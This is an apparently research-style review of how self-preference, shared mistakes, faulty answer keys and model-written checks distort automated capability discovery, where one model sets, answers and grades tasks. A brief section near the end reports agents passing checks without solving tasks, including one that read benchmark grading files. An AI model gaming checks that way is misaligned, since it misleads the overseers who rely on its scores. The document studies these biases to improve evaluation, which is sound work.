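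$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{false pass rate on the judge's own answers}}{\text{average false pass rate on unrelated models' answers}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two were clearly above 1 and the highest was 1.47. The ratios varied much more on programming problems, where the judge had to say whether a program would pass a given test. Qwen 3 235B had a ratio of 0.83, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.78, and GPT-5 had 20.

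GPT-5's ratio of 20 could be a rise from 0.1 to 2 percent or from 2 to 40 percent, and GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97 percent of its verdicts on the programs correct. Favouritism probably doesn't explain the whole ratio. GPT-5 was presumably trying to write a program that passes every test, so the tests it failed are the ones where its reasoning went wrong, and it may repeat that reasoning when it judges the program. Other models' programs contain mistakes that GPT-5 wouldn't have made and can easily see. Pombal and colleagues still report self-preference after controlling for difficulty and the quality of the judge.

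The third set was HealthBench, whose criteria for health conversations can't be checked by a program, so a vote of five judges from different model families served as the reference. GPT-5 overrated its own performance by about 4 points out of 100 relative to this vote. Self-preference was greater for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy.

Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was considerably stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they graded answers one at a time, perhaps because judges recognise their own answer more easily when they see it beside another. ACD's judge grades answers one at a time, so figures from two-answer studies probably overstate its self-preference.

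### Possible causes

An early explanation for self-preference was that models recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models could pick out their own text in tasks such as summarising news, and linked this ability to self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that the 2024 study's measure could count a preference for better answers as bias. But Pombal and colleagues also found a link between recognition and self-preference.

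Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer to 200 of the medical questions. The average gain fell about 8 percent, from 1.24 places with the names hidden to 1.15. Hiding the names therefore didn't reduce the bias and may have slightly increased it. ACD's judge doesn't receive the subject's name anyway. This result doesn't rule out recognition, because a judge can recognise a model's style without seeing its name.

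Judges may also favour answers from their own family partly because the text is familiar to them. A language model gives every token a probability, and text is familiar to it when these probabilities are high. Awuni and colleagues measured these probabilities for each judge and answer. The typical token had a probability of about 50 percent when the judge's own family had written the answer and 25 percent when another family had. In a regression with many controls, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116, when they added familiarity.

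The regression does not show that familiarity causes 61 percent of the preference. Its coefficients can shift when a variable is added, even if that variable explains nothing, and something else could make an answer both easier to predict and better liked. If the judge's family writes in clear, short steps, the judge may find such text predictable and also have good reason to value it. A better test would vary how predictable the text is while keeping its quality the same.

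Chen, Wang and colleagues came fairly close to this. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair in the same style and then ran the judges again. With an "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. For Qwen2.5-7B, in its chat-trained form, a humorous style lowered the score only from 8.4 to 5.9. Style seems to be part of the cause, and what remains may come from the content. (Rewriting could also help ACD's judge, but a rewriter may quietly correct a mistake, and then the judge is grading the rewriter.)

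#### Shared mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at content, specifically whether the judge and subject make the same mistakes. Their similarity score uses the formula for Cohen's kappa but defines observed and expected agreement differently. Observed agreement is how often two models choose the same option in a multiple-choice test, taking into account how confident each one is. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. The score is 0 for models that agree no more than their accuracies imply, and it rises as they share more mistakes.

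Nine judges then graded free-text answers from 39 models to thousands of hard questions in 14 subjects. The judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key, much as ACD's judge does. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Accurate models also tend to resemble each other, but marks still correlated with similarity after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

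In one example, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family, above Llama-3.1-70B. It marked 71 percent of the smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67 percent of the Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

Shared mistakes can explain this without any preference for familiar prose. In the last section's simple model, a judge that passes only answers matching its own has a false pass rate of $(1-s)\,m$, where $s$ is its chance of being right and $m$ is the chance of a shared mistake. Similarity, as Goel and colleagues define it, raises $m$. A judge that is right 60 percent of the time and applies the same procedure to every subject passes 4 percent of the wrong answers from a subject with $m = 0.1$ and 20 percent of those from a subject with $m = 0.5$.

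On this account, a judge from another developer is safer only if it makes different mistakes from the model it judges. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as they get more capable, so using another developer's judge may help less than it used to.

### What carries over to ACD

When GPT-4o grades only its own answers, each wrong answer it passes affects the archive in the same way whether or not it would also have passed that answer from another model. The survey of human graders covered this situation, so its F1 of 0.86 already includes the effect of any self-preference in that run. False passes outnumbered false fails, which could result from either self-preference or general leniency.

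Self-preference becomes a separate problem when someone compares two subjects. The invented judge from earlier passes 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Suppose it passes 30 percent of its own model's wrong answers, 1.5 times the rate for other models. If its own model and an unrelated one are each right half the time, it scores its own model at 60 percent and the other at 55 percent. Lu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Llama3-8B on the same 1,330 task families, using GPT-4o as the judge. The real gap between those models is surely much larger than 5 points, but the gap within a single cluster of tasks may not be.

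Nobody has measured self-preference in ACD, and the column contrast alone wouldn't do it. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, every judge had the same number of points to give out, so no judge could be more generous than another. A pass-or-fail judge can pass everything. To cancel out leniency as well as quality, one needs two judges and two subjects. These pass rates are invented:

| | GPT-4o's answers | Claude's answers |
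|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 85% | 80% |
| Claude as judge | 70% | 75% |

GPT-4o passes 15 percentage points more of GPT-4o's answers than Claude does. But it also passes 5 points more of Claude's answers, which can't be a preference for its own. The difference, $15 - 5 = 10$ points, depends on which model judges which answers, and is the sum of the two judges' preferences for their own answers. Either judge might account for all of it. Human grades for a sample of the answers would help to show how much each contributes.

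This test would need only a second judge and answers from both models to the same existing tasks. The choice of tasks matters, though, because the second judge may have written them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the tasks in ACD's third run, so making Claude the judge there would remove GPT-4o's preference for its own answers but leave Claude grading tasks it wrote.

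## What changes when one model both sets the tasks and scores the answers?

A model that fills every role in automated capability discovery may write tasks that suit it and may score its own answers leniently. Tasks that suit the model can make the results misleading even if the scoring is perfect. If GPT-4o mostly invents puzzles of a kind it solves well, its high success rate applies to those puzzles but not to puzzles in general.

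Researchers have found both effects, but their sizes vary a lot, and the evidence that they reinforce each other is weaker than it first looks. ACD's own runs can't separate the two effects.

### Three models testing each other

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured the two effects separately and together. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four languages that are scarce in training data: Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish. Each model wrote 200 texts per language. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the text graded the translations from 1 to 6 without a reference translation.

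Xu and colleagues turned the grades for each text into ranks and defined bias as

$$\text{bias} = \text{model's rank on its own benchmark} - \text{its average rank on the other two}$$

The unit is places in a ranking of three. A negative number means that the model's own benchmark puts it closer to first place than the others do. These are the average ranks:

| Translations by | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
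|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark. Claude's average rank was 1.123 on its own benchmark and 1.673 on the other two, a bias of −0.550, or about half a place. Eleven of the twelve single-language results were also negative, and the exception was Gemini on Kurdish, at +0.005.

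The researchers measured task-writing alone by grading the translations with MetricX-QE, an automatic translation metric unrelated to the three models. They had the models grade translations of human-written texts to measure scoring alone.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-writing alone | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Scoring alone | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
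| Both roles | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models were significantly more biased when they both wrote the tasks and scored the answers than when they only wrote the tasks. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound, but their results don't show that writing the tasks adds to the bias of a model that already scores the answers. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, scoring alone gave a larger bias than both roles together.

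The scoring-only test used different texts, so the researchers warn against comparing it directly with the others. Ranks also have a ceiling, as in the study of doctors' questions, because no model can rank higher than first. GPT-4.1's average rank on the other two benchmarks was 1.516, so its bias could not go beyond −0.516, although its two separate biases add up to −0.682.

### What the ranks leave out

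Ties also affect these figures. Without ties, the three models' ranks would add up to 6, but the average ranks on Claude's benchmark add up to only 4.1. Tied models apparently share the better rank, so a benchmark with many ties moves every model closer to first place. A rough correction is to subtract the average shift that a benchmark gives all three models. The biases when a model fills both roles then become −0.26 for Gemini, −0.40 for GPT-4.1 and −0.44 for Claude. These adjusted figures are not in the paper. All three models still show a bias, but Claude's stands out much less.

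A better rank may also reflect only a tiny difference in score. When the models translated from Chinese, Gemini gave its own translations 6.000 on average and the others 5.998. GPT-4.1 gave its own 5.987 and the others 5.986 and 5.980. Both ranked first on their own benchmarks, but a pass-or-fail judge would presumably have passed nearly everything, so we can't convert a bias of −0.261 places into a number of extra passes in ACD.

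The measure uses the other two models' rankings as the ground truth, so it can't detect a bias that all three share. *SHELF* (2026) describes a possible example from Gill and colleagues, who found that model-written versions of two reading tests were valid but easier for models than the human originals. If every scientist model wrote such tasks, the ranks might not change, but ACD's success rates would be too high.

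### Why a model's own texts might suit it

Part of the advantage seems to come from avoiding difficult material. In the main experiment, each model wrote a reference translation along with the text, although the graders didn't use it. Gemini's MetricX score, where lower is better, was 8.49 when it wrote only the Bemba text and 2.73 when it also had to supply a translation. GPT-4.1 and Claude showed the same pattern much more weakly. An ACD scientist that has to write code containing the correct answer may likewise avoid tasks it can't solve.

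The bias persisted when the models wrote texts without translations. Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to repetitive writing that differs from one model to another. The prompts varied the topic, length and style, but each model's texts were still more similar to each other than to the other models' texts. About 22 percent of Gemini's texts and 6 percent of GPT-4.1's repeated a phrase over and over. In one, Gemini repeated the Aymara word "lurawinak" more than fifty times, then translated the whole string as a sensible phrase, "various other activities".

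That example makes the advantage look larger than it was. Gemini's translations kept the repetition in 81 to 90 percent of its own faulty texts, depending on the language, while the other models' translations kept it in 87 to 95 percent. Claude's texts never had this repetition, yet Claude had the largest bias in both roles. Repetition may explain some of the task-writing bias, but it can't explain much of Claude's result.

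Using more varied texts reduced the bias somewhat. From each set of 200 texts, the researchers chose the 50 that least resembled the model's others and compared them with a random 50. The task-writing bias shrank from −0.207 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and went from −0.053 to +0.045 for Claude. When the models also did the scoring, Gemini's bias fell from −0.342 to −0.250, but the other two hardly changed, which makes sense because varying the texts doesn't make a lenient judge stricter.

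ACD's novelty filter also favours variety. But it compares short descriptions of the tasks, so it detects repeated subjects better than repeated phrasing.

### Is the bias smaller in English?

ACD's published tasks are mostly in English, where these biases were much smaller. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, the bias in both roles lay between −0.15 and +0.14. All three models write varied English, so their texts have fewer distinctive patterns.

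The researchers also tested open-ended prompts of the kind people use on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. Each model wrote the prompts and graded the answers:

| Language of the prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | +0.005 |
| Korean | +0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

GPT-4.1 looks equally biased in all three languages, but in English its benchmark moved all three models closer to first place, which suggests more ties. A small bias remains in English after the correction for ties, with figures of −0.06 for both Gemini and GPT-4.1 and −0.10 for Claude.

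These prompts are the closest match to ACD's open-ended tasks, so the large biases found in Bemba translation probably don't carry over to ordinary stories and recipes. They may be more relevant to Claude Sonnet 3.5's stranger tasks, such as inventing languages, where a model may also repeat a few patterns. No one has tested this.

Rankings are also more reliable when models differ greatly in ability. The three models' benchmarks rank three weaker open-weight models in the same order, with similar average ranks, apart from a GPT-4.1 bias involving one of them. So GPT-4o's benchmark can probably be trusted to rank GPT-4o above Llama3-8B, but not to measure the gap between them.

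### When the author's mistakes are in the answer key

A model can also favour itself without acting as a judge. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write multiple-choice tests with answer keys, so scoring only required comparing answers with the key. They calculated each model's relative score by dividing its accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of models. A model's self-bias is its relative score on its own test minus its relative score on a human-written test.

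The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average model gets 60 percent of the questions right, 0.103 is worth about 6 percentage points. The researchers then estimated three causes by changing one part of a test at a time:

| Cause | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions with the model's own key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
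| Choice of questions | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | Human questions reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The causes overlap, so their contributions add up to more than the total. Wrong answer keys account for 67 percent of that sum in mathematics and 80 percent in language understanding. The tasks themselves only slightly favoured the model that wrote them.

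Wrong keys matter so much because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose one model answers A to a question 80 percent of the time and B otherwise, while another answers A 40 percent of the time and B otherwise. If each is scored against a key it wrote in a separate attempt, the first matches its own key with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ and the second with probability $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$, an average of 0.60. Against each other's keys, they match with probability $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.44$. Yuan and colleagues prove that, whichever answer is correct, models in a group agree with their own keys on average at least as often as with a key from a randomly chosen member.

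The same can happen in ACD when the scientist supplies an answer key. If the key is wrong and the subject is the same model as the scientist, the subject may well give the same wrong answer and pass, however strict the judge is.

(A model doesn't always agree with its own key, though. In *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024), the most consistent of several older models chose the answer it had marked as right about 86 percent of the time, and the least consistent did little better than chance.)

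#### Mixing several authors

The remedy, also called SILENCER, has the models pool their lists of topics, reword each other's questions, and correct their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. It then combines their tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined test. Across the experiments, the average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. This used about 30 percent more tokens.

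Most of the improvement came from combining the tests. In mathematics, the first three steps lowered the self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100, and an equal mix of tests then lowered it to 0.022. The second drop is largely dilution, because each of the five models wrote only a fifth of the questions in the mix. The answer keys improved only from 87.7 to 89.2 percent correct, according to o3-mini, which was used in place of human graders here and in the estimate for choice of questions. Some of the models also seem to have seen the human-written tests in training, which raises their scores on those tests and makes their self-bias look smaller than it is.

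### Results from other kinds of task

*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests AI agents on model-written tasks and scores them by the effects of their actions. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own model family than on other tasks, but the gap varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 scored 25.5 points higher and GPT-5.4-mini 28.2 points higher, while MiniMax M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 19 points lower. These differences may arise because some families wrote easier tasks, which would raise every model's score on them.

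In *HypoTermQA* (2024), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both did better on questions written by Llama 2 than on questions written by GPT-3.5. Llama 2's questions were apparently easier, so its higher score on them isn't evidence of bias. In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), GPT-4.1 gained no advantage from writing the test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best whether GPT-4.1 or another model had written it.

A judge may also have an advantage on material it wrote. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 models by how well they judge model-written conversations. When the model writing the conversations changed from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. A scientist that judges answers to its own tasks may therefore agree more often with its own idea of the right answer, which helps only if that idea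 is correct.

### A scientist that looks for failures

The task-writers in these studies had no instructions to write tasks that they themselves would fail. ACD's scientist, however, is prompted to write tasks that could reveal "surprising capabilities or failures", and it can also make its drafts harder.

Adjusting tasks until the subject fails may counteract the bias from task-writing. Suppose two models are equally good but fail on different tasks. If the scientist model keeps adjusting its tasks until the first model fails, the second model will do better on the resulting set. If GPT-4o is both scientist and subject, its tasks may suit its style but also concentrate on its weaknesses.

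It isn't clear which effect is stronger in ACD. GPT-4o passed 89.2 percent of the tasks it wrote for itself, according to our calculation from the success rates that Lu and colleagues give for each cluster. That rate is high for a search that concentrated on failures, but the scientist also looks for surprising successes, and a lenient judge may have recorded some failures as passes.

### What ACD's runs can't separate

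GPT-4o was the judge in all of ACD's runs. Suppose we write a recorded success rate as a simple sum:

$$\text{success rate} = \text{ability} + \text{ease of tasks} + \text{leniency} + \text{bonuses}$$

Ability belongs to the subject, ease to the scientist's tasks, and leniency to the judge. There are four possible bonuses, any of which could be negative:

- $w$ if the scientist is also the subject, because the tasks suit it
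- $p$ if the subject is also the judge, because of self-preference
- $q$ if the scientist is also the judge, because it repeats its own misreading of a task
- $r$ for any further effect when one model has all three roles

When GPT-4o tested itself, its success rate included all four. When Lu and colleagues gave the same tasks to Llama3-8B, only $q$ remained. Subtracting the two rates removes the ease of the tasks, the judge's leniency and $q$:

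$$\text{GPT-4o's lead} = \text{difference in ability} + w + p + r$$

The lead is therefore the same whether GPT-4o is much better than Llama3-8B or only somewhat better and helped by the bonuses.

In the third run, Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the tasks, so GPT-4o as subject and judge kept only $p$. Subtracting that run from the first gives

$$\text{difference between the runs} = \text{difference in ease} + w + q + r$$

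GPT-4o passed 89.2 percent of its own tasks and 89.8 percent of Claude's, so this difference is −0.6 points. That doesn't show that GPT-4o gained nothing from writing the tasks, because its tasks may have been harder or easier than Claude's. If they were 10 points harder, the bonuses would add up to +9.4 points, and if they were 10 points easier, to −10.6.

GPT-4o also wrote fresh tasks for Llama3-8B, which passed 75.0 percent of them. This doesn't help, because both the subject and the tasks changed.

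*CoEval* (2026) doesn't let a model judge answers from its own vendor's models. In ACD, this rule would prevent part of the problem by removing $p$ and $r$, but the scientist model could still write tasks that suit it.

### A design that could separate the effects

Researchers could separate the effects by taking one model from each of three families and using each as scientist, subject and judge in every combination. This gives $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ cells. Three different models fill the roles in 6 cells, and a single model fills all three roles in 3. In the other 18, one model fills exactly two roles, with 6 cells for each pair of roles.

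People would need to grade answers from each of the nine combinations of scientist and subject, but all three judges can grade the same answers. With 100 answers from each combination, 900 human grades would be enough to check 2,700 judge verdicts. The human graders shouldn't know which model wrote a task or an answer.

The human grades alone would show whether tasks suit their authors. *ProMQA* (2024), a test about cooking videos, made a small version of this comparison with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A person graded the answers, and the scores out of 100 were:

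| | GPT-4o's questions | Gemini's questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answers | 22.8 | 36.4 |
| Gemini's answers | 14.0 | 12.7 |

In *ProMQA*, GPT-4o led Gemini by 8.8 points on its own questions and by 23.7 on Gemini's. The first lead would be larger if models did better on their own questions. In a separate comparison of judges, GPT-4o led by 5.9 points when it was the judge and by 6.9 when Gemini was, so neither seems to have favoured its own answers. But *ProMQA* had people check its questions and reference answers, which would have removed many of the kind of wrong answer keys that caused most of the bias in SILENCER. It also never varied the question writer, answerer and judge together.

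With 27 cells, researchers could take only the answers that people marked wrong and estimate how often each judge passed them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) uses a regression, similar to the one by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, that could be adapted to do this. The regression accounts for differences between judges, authors and items, but ACD would also need terms for the scientist and the four bonuses. The estimate of $r$ would show whether combining all three roles adds false passes beyond those from the separate pairs.

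The tasks would have to be harder than ACD's, because at a success rate of 89 percent, 100 answers contain only about 11 failures, too few to compare false pass rates between cells. The results would apply only to the three chosen models.

In the simplest version, the scientists would write their tasks without seeing any results, so no task would be adjusted to a particular subject. In a larger version, each scientist could adjust a separate set of tasks to each subject, and then all three subjects would attempt every set. This version would have 81 cells and would show how much the search for failures offsets the advantage of writing one's own tasks.

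## Do executable checks and answer keys solve the problem?

An executable check removes most of the biases of a model judge. A string comparison gives the same result whichever model wrote the answer, so it doesn't favour any model family, reward fluent prose or become more lenient on hard tasks. But in ACD the scientist model writes the code and any answer key, and a mistake in either affects every attempt by every subject. The results then look consistent, even though a failed task may have been "incorrectly implemented", a possibility mentioned in ACD's prompt.

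Audits have found such mistakes in a large share of the tasks in some well-known human-made benchmarks, and current models write checks that reject many correct solutions. Testing a check before using it would catch many of these errors, but only for tasks that code can check.

### Three checks for one equation

ACD's judge wrongly failed the answer "1, -2.5" to $2x^2 + 3x - 5 = 0$. Suppose the scientist had written code for this task instead. Here are three invented versions:

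```python
from fractions import Fraction

def exact(submission):
    return 1.0 if submission.strip() == "x = 1 or x = -5/2" else 0.0

def loose(submission):
    return 1.0 if "1" in submission and "2.5" in submission else 0.0

def parsed(submission):
    numbers = {Fraction(part) for part in submission.split(",")}
    return 1.0 if numbers == {Fraction(1), Fraction(-5, 2)} else 0.0
```

| Submission | Correct? | `exact` | `loose` | `parsed` |
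|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 or x = -5/2 | yes | pass | fail | fail |
| 1, -2.5 | yes | fail | pass | pass |
| -5/2, 1 | yes | fail | fail | pass |
| -1, 2.5 | no | fail | pass | fail |

The exact match rejects "1, -2.5" because the key has the same numbers in a different form. The loose match looks for digits and ignores the minus signs, so it accepts "-1, 2.5", which solves a different equation. The loose match also rejects the answer key itself, because the key has 5/2 where the code looks for 2.5.

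The last version compares numbers instead of text and does much better. It still fails "x = 1 or x = -5/2", because Python can't read that as a list of numbers and raises an error, which ACD scores as 0. If the instructions ask for numbers separated by a comma, this is fair. If they don't, it is a false fail. Whether a check is right therefore depends on the instructions as well as the code. (ACD's checklist for revising drafts does ask whether the instructions give the desired format.)

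Searching for expected text is just as risky in programming tasks. *SWE-Universe* (2026), a large collection of such tasks with model-written tests, rejects checks that only look for certain patterns in the code, because a program can contain the right patterns and still do the wrong thing.

### Errors in benchmarks that people made

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks based on real problems in open-source software. A model changes the code, and the change counts as working if it passes hidden tests from the developers' own fix. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these tasks, with three experts per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

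OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit of 138 of those 500 tasks. The audit covered the tasks that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the task description.

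In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered more than the description did. For example, one task's tests cover three bugs, but its description mentions only one of them.

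The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the 500. Choosing tasks this way also hides false passes. Models pass tests that are too lenient, so most tasks with lenient tests would be among the 362 that the audit left out. Reviewing only the surprising failures in ACD would hide false passes in the same way.

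Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a detail that was missing from the task but appeared in the software's release notes. ACD's tasks are newly written, so a subject is less likely to have memorised such details. But if the scientist and the subject are the same model, the subject may guess an unstated detail because it would have made the same choice.

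OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some had tests that covered too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. By the time OpenAI withdrew its advice, models had reached a pass rate of 80.3 percent. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10 percent of the total.

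Mathematics benchmarks can contain many errors, even when each question has a single answer. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, which is simple to compare with the key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the 350 problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Most of the errors were presumably in the problems or their answer keys.

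Errors may be much rarer in ACD's keys, because most of its tasks are far easier than a typical FrontierMath problem, which takes a researcher several hours. But experts had reviewed or carefully built all three of these benchmarks, while ACD adds a task family to its archive without anyone reading the scoring code.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* turns such problems into a checklist with two main criteria. *Task validity* means that a subject can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the check passes an attempt if and only if the attempt solves the task. Of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven had flaws of each kind. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics chips, overstated correctness by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied the numbers in the input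 but not their arrangement. One section of OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, understated an agent's performance by 28 points because websites had changed since the checks were written.

### How often models write bad checks

Nobody has published an error rate for ACD's scoring code. The closest measurement comes from *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 19 models wrote checks for 222 existing tasks that involve calling tools, changing a simulated environment or repairing software. Each model got the instructions and the environment, much as ACD's scientist has the details of its own task. The researchers then ran each check on hidden solutions, 4,993 in all, that they had already classed as correct or wrong.

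The table shows six of the 19 models. All figures are percentages averaged over tasks. A check that crashed or returned no verdict counts as an error in both columns.

| Model that wrote the check | Correct solutions not accepted | Wrong solutions not rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32.6 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.3 | 13.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.3 | 17.5 |
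| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 78.9 | 10.5 |

Every model was worse at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones. A check has to accept every valid solution, including ones its author didn't think of, whereas most wrong solutions fail for obvious reasons. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high hardly helped, changing the sum of its two accuracy rates by +0.5 points in one set-up and −1.3 in another.

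In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, 88 to 96 percent of the false fails came from checks that rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong. For example, one banking task allowed the agent to look up a customer's dispute history, but GPT-6 Astra's check omitted that operation from its list of permitted operations, so it rejected all nine correct solutions. GPT-6 Astra had tried to test the check, but its sample solution left out the same operation, and it ran out of test runs before any correct solution had passed.

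ACD's short text answers are easier to check than most of these tasks. The tool-call tasks are the most similar to ACD's because their checks mainly compare text and values. Averaged over the models, the checks accepted 79 percent of correct solutions on tool-call tasks, 40 percent on software repairs, and 28 percent on changes to an environment.

ACD's judge passed too many wrong answers, whereas these checks fail too many correct ones. Suppose checks with GPT-6 Astra's error rates grade a subject that answers 90 percent of 1,000 tasks correctly. They would fail about 293 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, so 76 percent of the reported failures would be false, compared with 53 percent for the hypothetical judge from earlier. If the subject answers only 10 percent of the tasks correctly, 42 percent of its reported successes would be false, compared with 67 percent for that judge. Replacing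 a judge with untested checks could therefore make surprising successes more trustworthy and surprising failures less so.

Research on unit tests, small programs that each check one part of a larger program, has found similar problems. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 72.1 percent of 14,320 model-written tests were usable. Tests that expected a wrong result made up 15.6 percent of the failures, and coverage tools don't detect these because they only measure how much code a test runs. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), only about half of the tests generated with plain prompting passed. According to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), model-written tests also tend to check for the kinds of mistakes the model makes, and they missed far more of the bugs in human-written programs than in model-written ones.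 This problem is less serious in ACD because its subjects are all models, but a subject from another model family could still make mistakes that the scientist's tests don't cover.

#### Hard tasks and broken tasks look alike

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied R-Zero, a system in which a small model invents mathematics questions and a copy of it learns by solving them. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the key. R-Zero keeps the questions on which 30 to 80 percent of the answers match the key, since these should be neither too easy nor too hard.

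Many of the questions had missing or contradictory conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol assessed 200 questions from each round, and the share it found valid fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth. Among fifth-round questions that passed the filter, the share was 27.6 percent. The filter probably lowered the share because contradictory questions divide the solver's answers just as hard questions do. GPT-5.6 Sol is itself a model judge, but its flags seem to be mostly right, since repairing the flagged questions raised the solver's average score after training from 46.5 to 49.9.

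ACD doesn't train its scientist, so its tasks won't necessarily get worse over time as R-Zero's did. But ACD also looks for tasks near the limit of the subject's ability, and broken tasks can easily look like hard ones. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by training the solver to answer "INVALID" to flawed questions and dropping any question that got this answer in more than half of nine attempts. ACD could also let its subject answer "INVALID", which would have suited the spatial reasoning task with its contradictory views.

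#### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also satisfy a check without doing the task, either by accident or because training has rewarded it for passing. *VerifierBench* includes solutions designed to do this, and the generated checks accepted between 0.8 and 13.6 percent of them, depending on the model. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that an agent could score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, without solving anything, because it had access to the files used for grading. ACD's subject has much less opportunity to do this because it only returns text and never sees the scoring code. An ACD-like system with agent tasks would have to prevent the subject from accessing the checks.

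### Testing a check

The simplest way to test a check is to run it on answers already known to be right or wrong. Yin and colleagues required their test cases to expose three useless checks: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. This takes at least one wrong answer, one right answer, and one right answer in a different form. Most of the bad checks in their study rejected everything, so a single correct answer would have exposed them.

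The model that writes a task can also supply the known answers. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), one model wrote the task, the check, an example solution and three wrong solutions. The system kept the task only if the check passed the example and failed the three wrong solutions. Training on such tasks raised the average success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 12.0 to 23.5 percent on four existing sets of tasks, so many of the generated tasks must have been sound. But if the model misreads its own task, the check and the example solution may share the error, and the filter will keep both, which is close to what happened in the banking task.

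A better test is to have another model, or a person, solve the task from the instructions alone. If the solution fails the check, then the task, the check or the solution is wrong, and someone can find out which. If it passes, a shared mistake is still possible but less likely.

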